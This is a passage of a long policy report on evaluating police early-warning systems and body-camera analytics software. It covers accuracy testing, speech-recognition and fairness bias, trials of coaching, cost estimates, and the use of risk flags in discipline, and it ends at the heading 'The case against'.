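Running the system silently for a few months is enough to show how many flags it produces each week, whether they are concentrated in one unit, and whether a broken data feed causes a surge in flags. Measuring accuracy requires waiting until the outcomes have had time to occur and investigators have finished their work. The result will also be rough. If the system flags 50 officers and 20 have the outcome, precision is 40%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%.

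Keeping the new system's flags sealed during the test run is risky because a flagged officer may injure someone, and the family's lawyer will ask why nobody looked at the flag. The department can reduce that risk by keeping its old system running throughout and having an outside body, such as a university, hold the new flags. It should also write down in advance that anyone who sees serious misconduct while checking footage must report it. Those reports will slightly affect the test, so the department should log them.

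### Why an update means testing again

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Updating a detector changes officers' counts and distorts the scores of any forecasting model trained on the old counts. If the new version finds 90% of recorded force instead of 80%, the model will give higher scores for the same conduct, because its weights were fitted to counts from a detector that missed more.

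After each update, the department should run the new version on its fixed set of labelled recordings and on a fresh sample, in case the supplier has tuned the software to the fixed set. It should then score the same past records with both versions and list every officer whose flag changes. If the list is long, someone needs to find out why. Waiting two years for outcomes after each update is impractical, but the new version can run in the background for a few months while the old one stays in use, and the contract has to allow this.

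Performance can also drift when a department changes its cameras, policies or staff, even if the software stays the same. For this reason, *Aequitas* recommends repeating a bias audit periodically.

### What outside tests of commercial products have found

Departments already use products that rate officers from body-camera audio. One of them, Truleo, uses automatic transcripts to rate how professionally an officer behaved. The police chief of Alameda, California, who brought in a pilot version, called it "an early warning system" for good behaviour as well as bad (Michigan Public, 2024).

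There is little evidence that such ratings are correct. Mustafa and Husain say that two US departments routinely used an audio system whose accuracy had not been assessed, citing a 2025 study by White, Watts, Malm and Navarrete of how officers accepted and used AI review of their footage. The departments were probably Apache Junction and Casa Grande in Arizona, where researchers ran a randomised trial of Truleo. Arnold Ventures, the charity that funded White and Malm's research, lists what the project set out to measure on its page *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body Worn Cameras?*. The list includes officers' and supervisors' perceptions, and behaviour such as stops, arrests and uses of force, but not a check of the software's ratings.

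That trial, *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, randomly assigned officers to work with or without Truleo for six months. One main outcome was "professionalism", which Truleo itself scored. Officers with the software were more likely to get high ratings, though the difference could have been due to chance. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because officers could raise their ratings by learning which phrases score well, without treating people better. Use of force, which the software did not score, is a more trustworthy outcome. It fell significantly in Apache Junction, but the combined results for the two departments weakened after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. They call for more research on the value of AI-generated ratings.

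*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two more randomised trials, in two large US agencies. AI auditing of footage reduced substandard conduct in an agency under a consent decree and made highly professional encounters more frequent in one without outside oversight. The trials measured whether auditing changes officers' conduct, not whether its ratings are accurate. Officers might behave better even under an inaccurate audit if they believe in it.

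Outsiders have tested one part of Truleo, its speech recognition. *FairLENS* (Wang, Cusick and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 speech recognisers, and Truleo's had the lowest average error rate for single speakers. Eight of the ten researchers worked at Axon, which sells its own transcription and so had little reason to favour Truleo. But the speakers were volunteers, mostly talking into phones in quiet rooms, and many were reading from scripts. Truleo's ratings could also be wrong even when its transcripts are accurate.

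Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, evaluate Truleo from a civil liberties perspective and call for independent testing of its claimed benefits. They also argue that the public, not the police, should own body-camera footage. Ownership affects testing because researchers who want to check a product's ratings currently usually need a police department to give them the recordings.

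A second product, TrustStat, has been examined more directly. Made by Polis Solutions, it uses language, voice and video to score how an officer treats people. *Artificial intelligence in police research* compared it with trained human coders on footage from Virginia Beach, where officers had taken a de-escalation course. The coders had noted specific acts, such as repeating commands, while TrustStat gave broad scores for qualities such as respect and calm.

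The two sets of results were weakly related. Officers who repeated commands got lower scores for respect, with a correlation of −0.38, so either measure accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. The correlation between empathy and respect was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The "clarity" score moved the opposite way from the others, rising when officers gave more commands and falling when coders saw more empathy. If a department added the scores together, they would partly cancel out.

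The researchers concluded that both methods showed the course had worked, but the evidence from each was different. The coders had found that trained officers were more likely to start a personal conversation, less likely to repeat commands and slightly more empathetic. TrustStat showed no significant change in any of the three, but higher scores for respect, calm and tone. Polis Solutions also sells the course, so the company was in effect using its software to evaluate its own training, although the software had no data on which officers had taken part. When the researchers asked how the software calculates its scores, the company refused to explain, citing trade secrets. It would presumably also refuse to explain them to an officer who wanted to contest a low score.

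*Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (Dolly, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), from the National Policing Institute, a research organisation, describes the other test. Several of the report's contributors work for Polis Solutions. The team compared TrustStat's ratings with those of police supervisors, academics and members of the public. All rated the same Dallas recordings for fair and respectful treatment. The three human groups' median scores ranged from 90.5 to 93.0 and TrustStat's was 89.5, and the team found no statistically significant difference between them.

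This evidence is much weaker than it seems. The test used only ten recordings, so it could miss large differences. TrustStat's raw scores ran from −0.02 to 0.26, so the team stretched them to fit the range of the human scores, which in itself brings the medians closer. Comparing medians also doesn't show whether the software and the people gave high scores to the same recordings, since shuffling TrustStat's scores among the recordings would leave its median unchanged. The team's chart of each recording does show agreement on most of them.

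TrustStat did worst on the two most difficult recordings, which showed people in distress who said little or nothing. On one, it scored the officer 17.2 for letting the person take part in the conversation, while the three human groups averaged between 11.3 and 11.5. The team left out traffic stops, use of force, and recordings with heavy accents, bad light or noise, partly to protect the people filmed. The test therefore covers almost none of the encounters that an early-warning system is meant to catch.

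### How bias gets into the record

Unlike random error, which affects everyone, bias affects some groups of officers or residents more than others. It can enter police data in several ways before any model processes the data.

Complaint records depend on who complains and whom investigators believe. If people in one neighbourhood have given up complaining, or investigators tend to disbelieve them, the officers who patrol there will have cleaner records and lower risk scores than officers elsewhere who behave the same way.

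Scores also depend on where the department sends officers. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* gives the example of an officer whom a system flags mainly because of recent dispatches, which turn out to have been a series of high-stress calls. The flag may be a correct forecast and still result from the dispatcher's choices. If a department gives its worst shifts to new recruits, or to officers without connections in the department, their scores will rise as a group.

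Complaint records also depend on which officers supervisors choose to write up. The Chicago records that Stoddard and colleagues used include supervisors' complaints about officers failing to fill in a report or being insubordinate. If two officers, Hale and Ortiz, each hand in four reports late, and their sergeant writes up Hale every time and Ortiz never, Hale will have four more complaints than Ortiz for the same conduct.

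### Speech recognition that errs more for some speakers

Software that scores what people say is another source of bias. A 2020 Stanford study, summarised in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), tested the speech recognisers of five large companies on interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers. The recognisers averaged 19 errors per 100 words for white speakers, 35 for Black speakers and more than 40 for Black men.

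The gap had narrowed by 2025 but was still there. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) measured errors per 100 words in four companies' speech recognisers, using recordings of people from the Pacific Northwest, including Mexican American (ChicanX) speakers and members of the Yakama, a Native American people.

| Recogniser | Caucasian American | African American | ChicanX | Yakama |
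|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7 | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| Apple | 14 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Google | 16 | 26 | 21 | 23 |
| IBM | 21 | 21 | 35 | 23 |
| Average | 15 | 20 | 23 | 21 |

Amazon's product made fewer errors for its worst-served group than any other company's product made for its best-served group. But it still made nearly twice as many errors for ChicanX speakers as for Caucasian speakers, so a department that picked the most accurate product would not have removed the bias.

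These differences grow when software has to catch a whole phrase. If errors occur independently in each word at the average rates above, the recogniser would get all three words of "I don't consent" right about 61% of the time for a Caucasian speaker, 51% for an African American speaker and 46% for a ChicanX speaker. Software that checked transcripts for people refusing a search would therefore miss more refusals by some groups, and the officers who ignored those refusals would be less likely to be identified. The bias can also hurt officers. If the recogniser mishears an officer because of their accent, the transcript may omit the greeting and the reason for the stop, which would lower the officer's courtesy score.

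Wang and colleagues recorded scripted police dialogues on body-worn cameras indoors and outdoors, and found that noisy settings reduced speech-recognition accuracy more for some groups than for others. A product that is equally accurate for all groups in a quiet room may therefore not be on a street. They measured fairness as the average gap between each group's error rate and the product's overall rate. A recogniser that gets half of everyone's words wrong is perfectly fair by this measure, so a buyer has to look at accuracy as well.

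A department testing for these gaps needs to know which group each speaker belongs to. Wang and colleagues asked their volunteers, and a department can ask its officers, but it can't ask everyone its cameras film. Guessing people's race from video causes other problems, and Mustafa and Husain chose not to do it. They point out that, as a result, their failure to find a disparity is not evidence that none exists.

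### Bias in who gets a flag

A department can test for bias in the flags by comparing error rates between groups of officers. *Aequitas* reports such an audit of the police model that went into use in 2017. The audit used two main measures, the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) and the false omission rate (the share of unflagged officers who go on to have an adverse event). Divorced officers had a higher false discovery rate than the comparison group, as did African American officers to a lesser extent. The false omission rate was slightly higher for women, divorced officers and African American officers.

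The auditors looked at both wrong flags and missed officers because which error is worse depends on what follows a flag. Wrong flags matter most if the result could hurt the officer, but if the result is help, it is worse to miss someone who needed it.

Evaluators have to choose how large a gap between groups counts as bias. One common rule, which *Aequitas* gives as an example, accepts a ratio of 0.8 to 1.25 between two groups' rates. This can be very lax. About 72% of the model's top 100 flags were wrong. If the comparison group had that error rate, another group could have 90% wrong flags and still pass, although only 10% of its flags would be right, compared with 28%. In small groups, a difference of a few officers can look like bias. If 15 of the 100 flagged officers were divorced, four correct flags among them would match the average, while two would look like serious bias.

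*Aequitas* also audited models for criminal justice and HIV care, and found more bias in the methods they would replace. It reports no such comparison for the police model. A department should make this comparison, because its old thresholds may be worse than the new software and may never have been checked.

Fairness measures can also give opposite answers about the same flags. Suppose 100 officers in one group of 1,000 will later have a sustained complaint, and 50 will in another group of the same size. If the system has a precision of 40% and a recall of 40% in both groups, it treats them equally by those two measures. But it wrongly flags 60 of the 900 officers who will not have a sustained complaint in the first group (6.7%), and 30 of the 950 in the second (3.2%), so their false positive rates are unequal.

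| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Officers with the outcome | 100 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 20 |
| All officers flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged without the outcome | 60 | 30 |
| Officers without the outcome | 900 | 950 |
| Share of those officers flagged | 6.7% | 3.2% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system finds the same share of future misconduct in each. But an officer who will do nothing wrong is twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The officers' union could correctly cite this difference as evidence of bias, while the supplier could correctly cite the first two results as evidence of fairness.

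The false-positive rate follows from the other three numbers:

false-positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

The false-positive rate for the first group is 0.1 ÷ 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.7%. If precision and recall are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false-positive rates must also differ, unless the system makes no false flags. Better software can reduce the difference, but some will remain as long as the system makes false flags.

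The department could equalise the false-positive rates by flagging fewer officers in the first group. If precision stayed at 40%, it would flag about 47 officers instead of 100, and find 19 instead of 40 of the 100 officers with the outcome. The harm from missing the other 81 would fall on the residents who meet them. Precision would probably rise a little with the stricter threshold, so the department might miss fewer than 81.

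Only a large department could detect the gap, because an auditor would need about 600 officers without the outcome in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 6.7% from one of 3.2%. In a force of 1,000 with 100 officers from a minority, an audit that finds no difference is weak evidence that none exists.

### Why a calibrated score can still be biased

Stoddard and colleagues tested the Chicago model for calibration, meaning that officers with similar scores should have similar rates of later misconduct whatever their race. The model did not use race as an input. It flagged White, Black and Hispanic officers at roughly equal rates for on-duty misconduct, and the flagged officers in each group had roughly equal rates of later on-duty misconduct. The off-duty model flagged Black officers more often than others, but flagged officers had off-duty complaints at about the same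 rate in every group, so it also passed the calibration test.

Comparing predicted with actual outcomes for each group of officers catches a model that exaggerates one group's risk. If sergeants file complaints against some officers more readily than others, and the model uses those complaints to predict something sergeants don't control, its scores for those officers will be too high. The auditor will see that fewer of them had the outcome than the model predicted.

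A calibration test can't reveal bias in the recorded outcome, because it treats that outcome as the truth. Suppose that 100 officers in each of the two groups really break the rules. Investigators prove all 100 cases in the first group but only 50 in the second, because they give officers there the benefit of the doubt. The records would then be exactly those in the table, and the system would pass the test because 40% of the flagged officers in each group have a proven case.

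If luck decides which cases investigators prove in the second group, 40 of its 50 flagged officers actually broke the rules, not 20. Flags are then correct 80% of the time in the second group and 40% of the time in the first. The two groups behave identically, yet the system flags twice as many officers in the first. An officer who has done nothing wrong has a 6.7% chance of being flagged in the first group and a 1.1% chance in the second. An auditor who has only the department's findings cannot tell that the groups behave identically or that the system's error rates differ between them.

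Stoddard and colleagues write that the higher rate of off-duty flags for Black officers could reflect a real difference or biased data, and that it is hard to tell which. People may, for example, complain about Black officers over lesser things. To check, the researchers compared how often investigators sustained the off-duty complaints against flagged officers, and found 28.3% for Black officers and 28.9% for White officers. If people were complaining about Black officers on weaker grounds, investigators should have sustained a smaller share of those complaints. The similar rates are somewhat reassuring, but this assumes the investigators were even-handed. If they were also readier to believe complaints against Black officers, the two biases could cancel out and leave the rates similar.

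To find a bias in the outcome, a department needs a measure of conduct that doesn't depend on the same supervisors and investigators. The random audit of shifts can provide one if it is large enough. Reviewers who don't know the officers record how often each group broke the rules on camera, and the department compares this with how often its investigators sustained complaints against each group. If the groups broke the rules equally often on video but had complaints sustained at different rates, the complaint records are probably biased. The reviewers may also be prejudiced, and they can usually see or hear which group an officer belongs to.

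Written files are easier to anonymize than footage. A department could take a few hundred old complaints, remove the names and anything that identifies the officer's race or sex, and have investigators decide them again without knowing the original result. If the findings change more often for one group than for another, a model trained on the original findings has learned from decisions that treated the groups differently.

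## Responding to a flag with review, training or support

Even an early-warning system that passes every test for error and bias only produces a list of names, so any fall in harm has to come from what supervisors do with the list. Researchers know far less about how supervisors should respond than about forecasting. In two randomised trials, coaching or training reduced officers' use of force for a limited time, but no published trial seems to have tested either on officers flagged by an early-warning system.

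### From an alert to a decision

When Hale's third force report sets off the flag in October, the sergeant first needs to see why. The alert should list the three incidents, link to the reports and recordings, and show how Hale compares with colleagues. An average officer on Hale's shifts would have used force 3.3 times, so the sergeant can see that Hale's count is ordinary. If a forecasting model raised the flag, the alert should list the inputs that raised the score most, because the sergeant can't check a bare "12% risk". The alert should also show how many of Hale's encounters have no usable recording.

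Next, the sergeant watches each encounter from the start, including footage from colleagues' cameras. Routine deletion may already have erased the February recording, so the department should keep every recording of an event that counts towards a flag. The sergeant also needs to see some of the work that Hale didn't report. If Hale makes 100 recordings a month, about 300 are still stored, and a random sample of five would have less than a 2% chance of including the August shove. The sergeant is more likely to find it if software first ranks the 300 by how much each transcript resembles a stop, as the Stanford team did in New York.

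The sergeant then records separately whether the listed events are accurate and, if they are, whether they show anything to worry about. If Ortiz threw the punch, the department has a data error to fix. A department that files both inaccurate flags and accurate flags that raise no concern as "closed, no action" can't tell whether its detector is faulty or its threshold is too crude. Separate entries might have shown why Los Angeles closed 70% of its alerts without action. Someone outside the chain of command should also review a random sample of closed flags without seeing the sergeant's decision, since the sergeant may be protecting the officer or may be the source of the complaints.

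The choice of response should follow from what the review finds.

| What the review finds | Response | What to check later |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate events that the workload explains | No action, with the reason on file | Whether a second reviewer agrees |
| A habit visible on the footage, such as grabbing people before speaking to them | Coaching by the supervisor, using the recording | A random sample of later recordings |
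| A gap in skill, such as handling people in a mental health crisis | Training | Force per shift, against similar officers who had no training |
| Signs of trouble outside work, such as absences or drinking | Counselling or treatment | Whether the officer attended, but not what the officer said |
| A long run of distressing calls | A temporary change of duties | Whether events fall by more than the quieter work explains |

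According to the Council on Criminal Justice, the usual first step is a meeting in which the supervisor and officer review past incidents, discuss how to handle similar ones and agree on a plan. The Council suggests using body-camera footage in these meetings and stresses that departments must check that officers follow the plan.

Giving every flagged officer the same course would probably fail many of those who need help. Stoddard and colleagues found that, among the 1% of Chicago officers with the highest risk of on-duty misconduct, 17.6% had an off-duty complaint in the next two years, 3.7 times the average. Nearly a third of the officers at highest risk on duty were also at high risk off duty. Tactical training may do little for an officer whose trouble starts with drinking. Treatments exist for addiction, trauma and depression, though most of the evidence for them comes from civilians.

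A change of duties needs the most care, because moving Hale back to day shifts would lower the count even if Hale's behaviour stayed the same, and losing night work or overtime can feel like a penalty.

### What to tell the officer, and when a flag should end

The officer should see the same list of events as the sergeant, along with the comparison group, the names of anyone else who can see the flag, and a way to correct mistakes. Before the system starts, the department should explain the limits of any promise of support, including that a sergeant who sees a possible crime on the footage has to report it. The Council on Criminal Justice suggests publishing the risk factors the system uses and force-wide totals of flagged officers and the services they received.

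According to the Council, some experts worry that flagged officers may feel persecuted and that the added stress could lead to more of the events the system is supposed to prevent.

No study seems to have tested how long a flag should last. Hale's flag loses its basis the following February, when the first event leaves the 12-month window. A sensible rule would close the flag then, unless a new event has occurred or a plan is still running. It would also stop the software from raising a second flag from the same events. A flag from a two-year forecast could last longer if the department rescores the officer every few months. Supervisors should no longer see a flag once it closes, so that Hale's next sergeant doesn't start with a warning about Hale. The department still needs to keep a locked copy to test the system.

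If nobody has reviewed a flag within a set period, such as 30 days, the software should send it to a commander rather than let it expire.

### How Chicago's pilot worked in practice

Chicago's Officer Support System seems to have suffered from this kind of neglect. The University of Chicago Crime Lab began work on it in 2016, and the police began piloting it in one of the city's 22 districts in September 2020. Under the Chicago Police Department's draft directive *Officer Support System (OSS)* (2021), a supervisor would connect each flagged officer with the most suitable support, and the department would not use the system in performance evaluations.

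The best account of what happened is an October 2022 letter to the police superintendent from Roseanna Ander, the Crime Lab's executive director, described in WTTW News' *System Designed to Alert Chicago Police Brass About Officers With Multiple Complaints* (2023). The first version of the software was hard to use, and a second replaced it in April 2021. Even in the pilot district, commanders did not use the system as intended, and alerts "did not appear to be addressed in a timely manner". Plans to expand stalled while officials worked on other reforms, such as having each officer regularly report to the same supervisor. That reform may have needed to come first, since a sergeant who rarely sees an officer can't do much to coach them. Transferring staff to patrol then slowed the work even in the pilot district.

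Ander's lab helped design the system, so Ander had some interest in blaming the department for the delays. But the department did not answer WTTW's detailed questions about them. Nobody seems to have published how many officers the pilot flagged or what supervisors did in each case, so the pilot offers almost no evidence on whether the help worked.

The replacement for that system isn't running yet. In *Independent Monitoring Report 13*, which covers the second half of 2025, the court-appointed monitor (Hickey, 2026) rated Chicago in preliminary compliance, the lowest of three levels, with all 23 of the consent decree's paragraphs on early intervention. The most recent to reach that level was a requirement for adequate funding, which the city met by documenting the money. Hickey doesn't report the number of flagged officers in the section on the system.

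O'Malley said every alert in the replacement will lead to an action plan for that officer, which supervisors will build, track and evaluate. In April 2026 the department was still setting up the unit to run it. Staffing is the obvious risk, given what happened to the pilot. In October 2026 Hickey said staffing "remains a critical challenge" for the reforms as a whole (WTTW News, *CPD Now in Full Compliance With 32% of Consent Decree*, 2026).

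Hickey's team watched meetings of the Chicago board that examines force incidents and found that members mostly summarised each event, when they should have examined the decisions that led up to it. The division that supports the board had a backlog of cases and too few staff. A sergeant who receives an early-warning alert has to do much the same kind of review and could run into the same problems.

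### Studies of whether early-warning systems reduce harm

In 2021 the Council on Criminal Justice concluded that early-warning systems may reduce misconduct, but that very little research shows they cause a reduction. The main evaluations vary widely in the strength of their evidence.

| Evaluation | Comparison | Result | Could regression to the mean explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged officers in Minneapolis | Their own earlier records | Complaints down 67% | Yes |
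| Flagged officers in New Orleans | Their own earlier records | Complaints down 62% | Yes |
| 44 officers in Australia | Their own earlier records | Complaints down 71% | Yes |
| 526 officers in New Zealand | Their own earlier records | Complaints down 73% | Yes |
| 118 flagged officers sent for training | 118 matched officers without it | Complaints fell equally in both groups | No |
| 94 agencies that adopted a system | The same agencies before adoption | No significant change in complaints about force | No |
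| Seattle officers coached by supervisors | Officers picked at random to go without | Force down 15% to 50%, complaints unchanged | No |

Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more typical ones, could account for all of the first four results. It produced a 63% fall in the earlier example, and the fall is even larger for rarer events. If every officer averages half a complaint a year, those who happen to reach three in one year will average 84% fewer the next. The size of the New Zealand study doesn't reduce this bias, which is the same for 500 officers as for 50. The help may have worked in all four places, but the figures would look much the same if it hadn't.

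The matched study is the strongest evidence that an intervention failed, though it covers one training programme in one department. The comparison of average complaint rates across 94 agencies is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could easily miss a small change. Based on the Chicago figures, flagging 5% of officers and cutting their misconduct by a fifth would lower total misconduct by only about 4%.

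### Trials of coaching and training

The 2018 Seattle study by Owens, Weisburd, Amendola and Alpert is the best test of what a supervisor might do after a flag. The researchers gave officers a risk score based on the level of crime on their beat and on their sick days, second jobs and overtime in the past month. They then randomly assigned high-risk officers to coaching or no coaching. In each session, a supervisor chose a recent incident, such as an urgent call or one that ended in an arrest, whether or not the officer had done anything wrong, and asked the officer to explain their thinking at each point.

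The coached officers made 25% fewer arrests per incident just after the sessions and 12% fewer several weeks later, according to the Council on Criminal Justice. Their use of force fell by 15% to 50%, depending on the period. Complaints against them did not change measurably. Because officers were randomly assigned to coaching, any fall caused by regression to the mean would appear in both groups.

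The range for the fall in force is wide, from 15% to a half. Stoddard and colleagues put the fall in arrests at about one-sixth. If force fell by half, coached officers used about 40% less force per arrest, but if it fell by only 15%, they used about the same amount per arrest and made fewer arrests. That could still be a good result, since officers seem to have settled more incidents without an arrest.

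The trial's results also may not apply to early-warning systems that flag officers for past conduct. The risk score ignored past complaints and uses of force, so the coaching went to officers in demanding circumstances, not necessarily those with the worst records. An officer with ten complaints might respond to coaching better than the average officer in the Seattle trial, or not at all.

Stoddard and colleagues also rely on a second randomised trial, by Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023). It tested a course that taught officers that they can misread a situation and should consider other explanations before they act. Officers who took the course used force 22% less and made fewer discretionary arrests, the kind that may do little for public safety. The benefit was temporary in both trials, so Stoddard and colleagues suggest repeating the training and using risk scores to decide who gets the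 refresher more often.

The recent randomised trials of automated body-camera review, in Arizona and in two large agencies, tested software that assesses officers' everyday work. They therefore provide little evidence on what a sergeant should do with the few officers at the top of a risk list.

### Whether cheap targeting pays for itself

Stoddard and colleagues used these trials to estimate whether it is worth choosing officers for training by their records. They assumed that the training cuts misconduct by 20%, and compared training the officers with the most complaints in the past two years with training the same number picked at random. The measure they used is the marginal value of public funds:

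value = what the public would pay for the benefit ÷ (cost of the tool − savings to the government)

If the savings exceed the cost, the government gets both the benefit and extra money, and economists by convention call the value infinite. The savings come from fewer lawsuit payouts and complaint investigations. The table compares them with the cost of setting up the ranking in a force of Chicago's size. Its last column shows the effect of a weaker course, which reduces the savings proportionally.

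| Share of officers flagged | Savings a year if training cuts misconduct by 20% | Years to repay $500,000 | Years to repay if the cut is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $336,000 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 2% | $551,000 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 5% | $882,000 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

Most departments don't pick officers at random, so the team also compared the ranking with choosing the officers with the most sustained complaints. At a 2% flagging rate, the savings fell to $285,000 a year, which would still repay the cost in under two years.

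The case for a full machine-learning model is much weaker. At the same rate, it would save $638,000 a year, only $87,000 more than the ranking, and could cost $4.5 million more to build. At that price, the extra accuracy would take about 50 years to pay for itself in one city. The team points out that several similar cities could share one model if it worked in all of them.

The 20% is the least certain part of the estimate. It comes from the trial by Dube and colleagues, who measured a fall in the use of force over a limited period, while the savings depend on complaints and lawsuits over years. In Seattle, the use of force fell but complaints didn't. The comparison also assumes that the department pays for the same training either way, so the training cost cancels out. The result therefore supports choosing officers by their records once a department has a course that works, but it doesn't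 show that the course is worth buying. The hours supervisors spend reviewing flags would be an extra cost.

### Why a high risk score doesn't show who will benefit

When the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) announced the study, it said the scores could help direct supervisors' time, training and mental health services "to those who will benefit most". The study's data can't show that, because they can be used to identify officers who are likely to get into trouble, but not those whom a training course would keep out of it.

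Suppose one group of 100 officers has a 12% risk of a sustained complaint, mostly because of drinking, and a second group of 100 has a 6% risk because of a habit of grabbing people at traffic stops. A course on traffic stops halves the second group's risk but doesn't change the first group's. The department would therefore prevent three complaints by sending the second group, and none by sending the first group because its scores are higher.

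Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that organisations should judge a prediction tool as an intervention, by what happens to people after it is in use. They give examples from other fields. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropout suggested that it had little or no effect on pupils. At Georgia State University, a programme that used student data to guide advisers raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. When researchers randomly gave some employment caseworkers a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker, the caseworkers mostly ignored it, much as supervisors in Chicago seem to have done with their alerts.

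A police department can test whether coaching works by holding a lottery among officers near the threshold. Suppose a force of 12,500 can coach 625 officers. It coaches the 250 with the highest scores, because refusing them help would be hard to defend. It then draws 375 at random from the next 750 on the list. The total is still 625, so the lottery requires no extra coaching. After a year, the department compares all 375 winners with all 375 losers, including any winners who never attended. If the coaching worked, the department then offers it to the losers.

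The outcome measured in a trial has to be common enough to show a difference. If about 5% of these officers would otherwise have a sustained complaint, the department would need nearly 7,000 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Use of force is a better choice. If these officers average three uses a year, with slightly more variation than chance would produce, 375 in each group are enough to detect a fall of about 14%. But if the benefit lasts only three months, as the earlier trials suggest it might, the department would need about 525 in each group to detect even a 20% fall over that period. Smaller forces would have to pool their results.

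To compare coached officers with uncoached ones, reviewers should count uses of force in randomly chosen recordings without knowing who was coached. If the counts came from officers' own reports, coaching could look harmful because coached officers may become more careful about filing them.

The lottery's result would apply to officers near the threshold, the ones a department needs to know about when deciding whether to flag more people or fewer. If officers who win the lottery do no better than those who lose, the department could flag only the 250 officers with the highest scores and spend the money on a different kind of help. To learn which officers benefit from which help, it would have to run lotteries across a wider range of scores and between different kinds of support, such as coaching and counselling.

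A department that won't assign help by lottery can compare officers just above a fixed threshold, who get help, with those just below it, who don't. The two groups should otherwise be nearly identical. This method needs more officers than a lottery does, and it fails if sergeants can keep an officer below the threshold, for example by not writing up a late report.

### Using the system to reward good work

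Some people want these systems to identify good policing as well. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day UK workshop in which 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics discussed 13 uses of AI in small groups. Of the five groups that rated automated review of body-camera footage for misconduct, four called it a medium risk, meaning that police should use it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks, and one placed it between low and medium.

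Most groups saw real potential for the software to raise professional standards and public confidence, especially if it also highlighted "positive behaviour", which they thought would win officers' cooperation. They questioned how much it could add when officers can leave their cameras off, and worried that supervisors without time to watch the footage would rely on the software instead. Some also wondered whether constant recording would make officers less open and empathetic. The participants were recruited largely through the networks of a national plan to reduce racial disparities in policing, so their views may not match those of most officers or the public.

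Among the same participants, all four groups that rated software for predicting whether a person will reoffend called its risk unacceptable. Participants suggested asking what would help the person avoid reoffending. Nobody asked them about risk scores for officers, which raise a similar question.

The regression problem also applies to rewards. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical officers, 135 use no force in a given year. Those officers will average two uses each the next year whether or not the chief commends them, but a chief who does may conclude that praise made them careless. Officers may also have low counts because they work at a desk or hang back while colleagues struggle with a suspect. It is safer to praise an officer for something a person has seen on a recording, such as talking a frightened man into putting down a knife.

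Rewards could also undermine the promise that a flag only leads to support, because officers could reasonably see a system used for both praise and warnings as a way of grading them. Chicago's draft directive left recognition of good work to the separate performance evaluation system. A department could also reduce the risk by using the software to suggest recordings for praise without keeping a running score for each officer.

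## Using flags in discipline, assignment and dismissal

A flag can lead a reviewer to a recording of a specific act, which the department then punishes. A department can also treat the flag itself as the reason, and transfer or dismiss an officer because a model predicts misconduct. The department has used the flag as proof if the other evidence in the file would not support its decision.

In 2026 London's Metropolitan Police dismissed James Deller, the head of its volunteer officers, after an investigation that used Palantir's software. Deller had used a work phone to photograph intimate images of a woman, which had been sent so that they would vanish after one viewing, according to Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe*. A flag seems to have led to proof of what Deller did with the phone in July and August 2025, and the hearing could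 decide the case on that conduct regardless of how the software had identified it.

Much of what such software finds is weaker evidence of misconduct. In *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, the force's deputy commissioner, Jukes (2026), told the mayor's office that the pilot had uncovered 7,000 anomalies that "may indicate error or manipulation". Careless and fraudulent entries can look the same in a database, and Jukes doesn't say how many of the anomalies were of each kind.

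Investigators can also mistake a lead for proof. R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) describes a Tennessee woman who spent five months in jail for frauds in a state she had never visited, because investigators trusted a false facial match. An investigator who knows that an officer has a high risk score may likewise see misconduct in an unclear video, so the department should keep the score out of the investigator's file.

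### The case for using the data in personnel decisions

Supporters of using flags in discipline argue that investigators judge each complaint separately and so miss patterns. Suppose an officer has five unproven complaints from five unconnected people, and each is 40% likely to be true. An investigator who can uphold a complaint only if it is more likely than not to be true will reject all five. But the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, even though the department can't tell which.

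The 92% chance that at least one complaint is true assumes that the complaints are independent and that each has a 40% chance of being true, a figure nobody can measure. If the five complainants know each other, or the true chance for each complaint is 10%, the combined chance could be 41% or less. Even at 92%, a hearing has to decide what the officer did before it can choose a penalty.

Supporters also point to managers who had warnings and did nothing. The Metropolitan Police employed Wayne Couzens, who murdered Sarah Everard in 2021, and David Carrick, a serial rapist. Two inquiries told the force to "join the dots" between separate reports about an officer. It responded with Operation Assure, which reviewed the security clearance (vetting) of officers with serious allegations on file. In 18 months, 96 officers resigned or were sacked after losing their clearance, according to the Metropolitan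 Police's *Met wins legal challenge as part of determined drive for higher standards*. In one case, intelligence checks found that an officer had been arrested in the United States after travelling to meet a 13-year-old girl.

Opponents can answer that these warnings were specific. An arrest abroad or several reports of rape would alarm any manager who read them, so the problem was that managers failed to read the file or act on it. A score adds little in such cases, and a manager who ignored the reports could also ignore the score.

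### The case against

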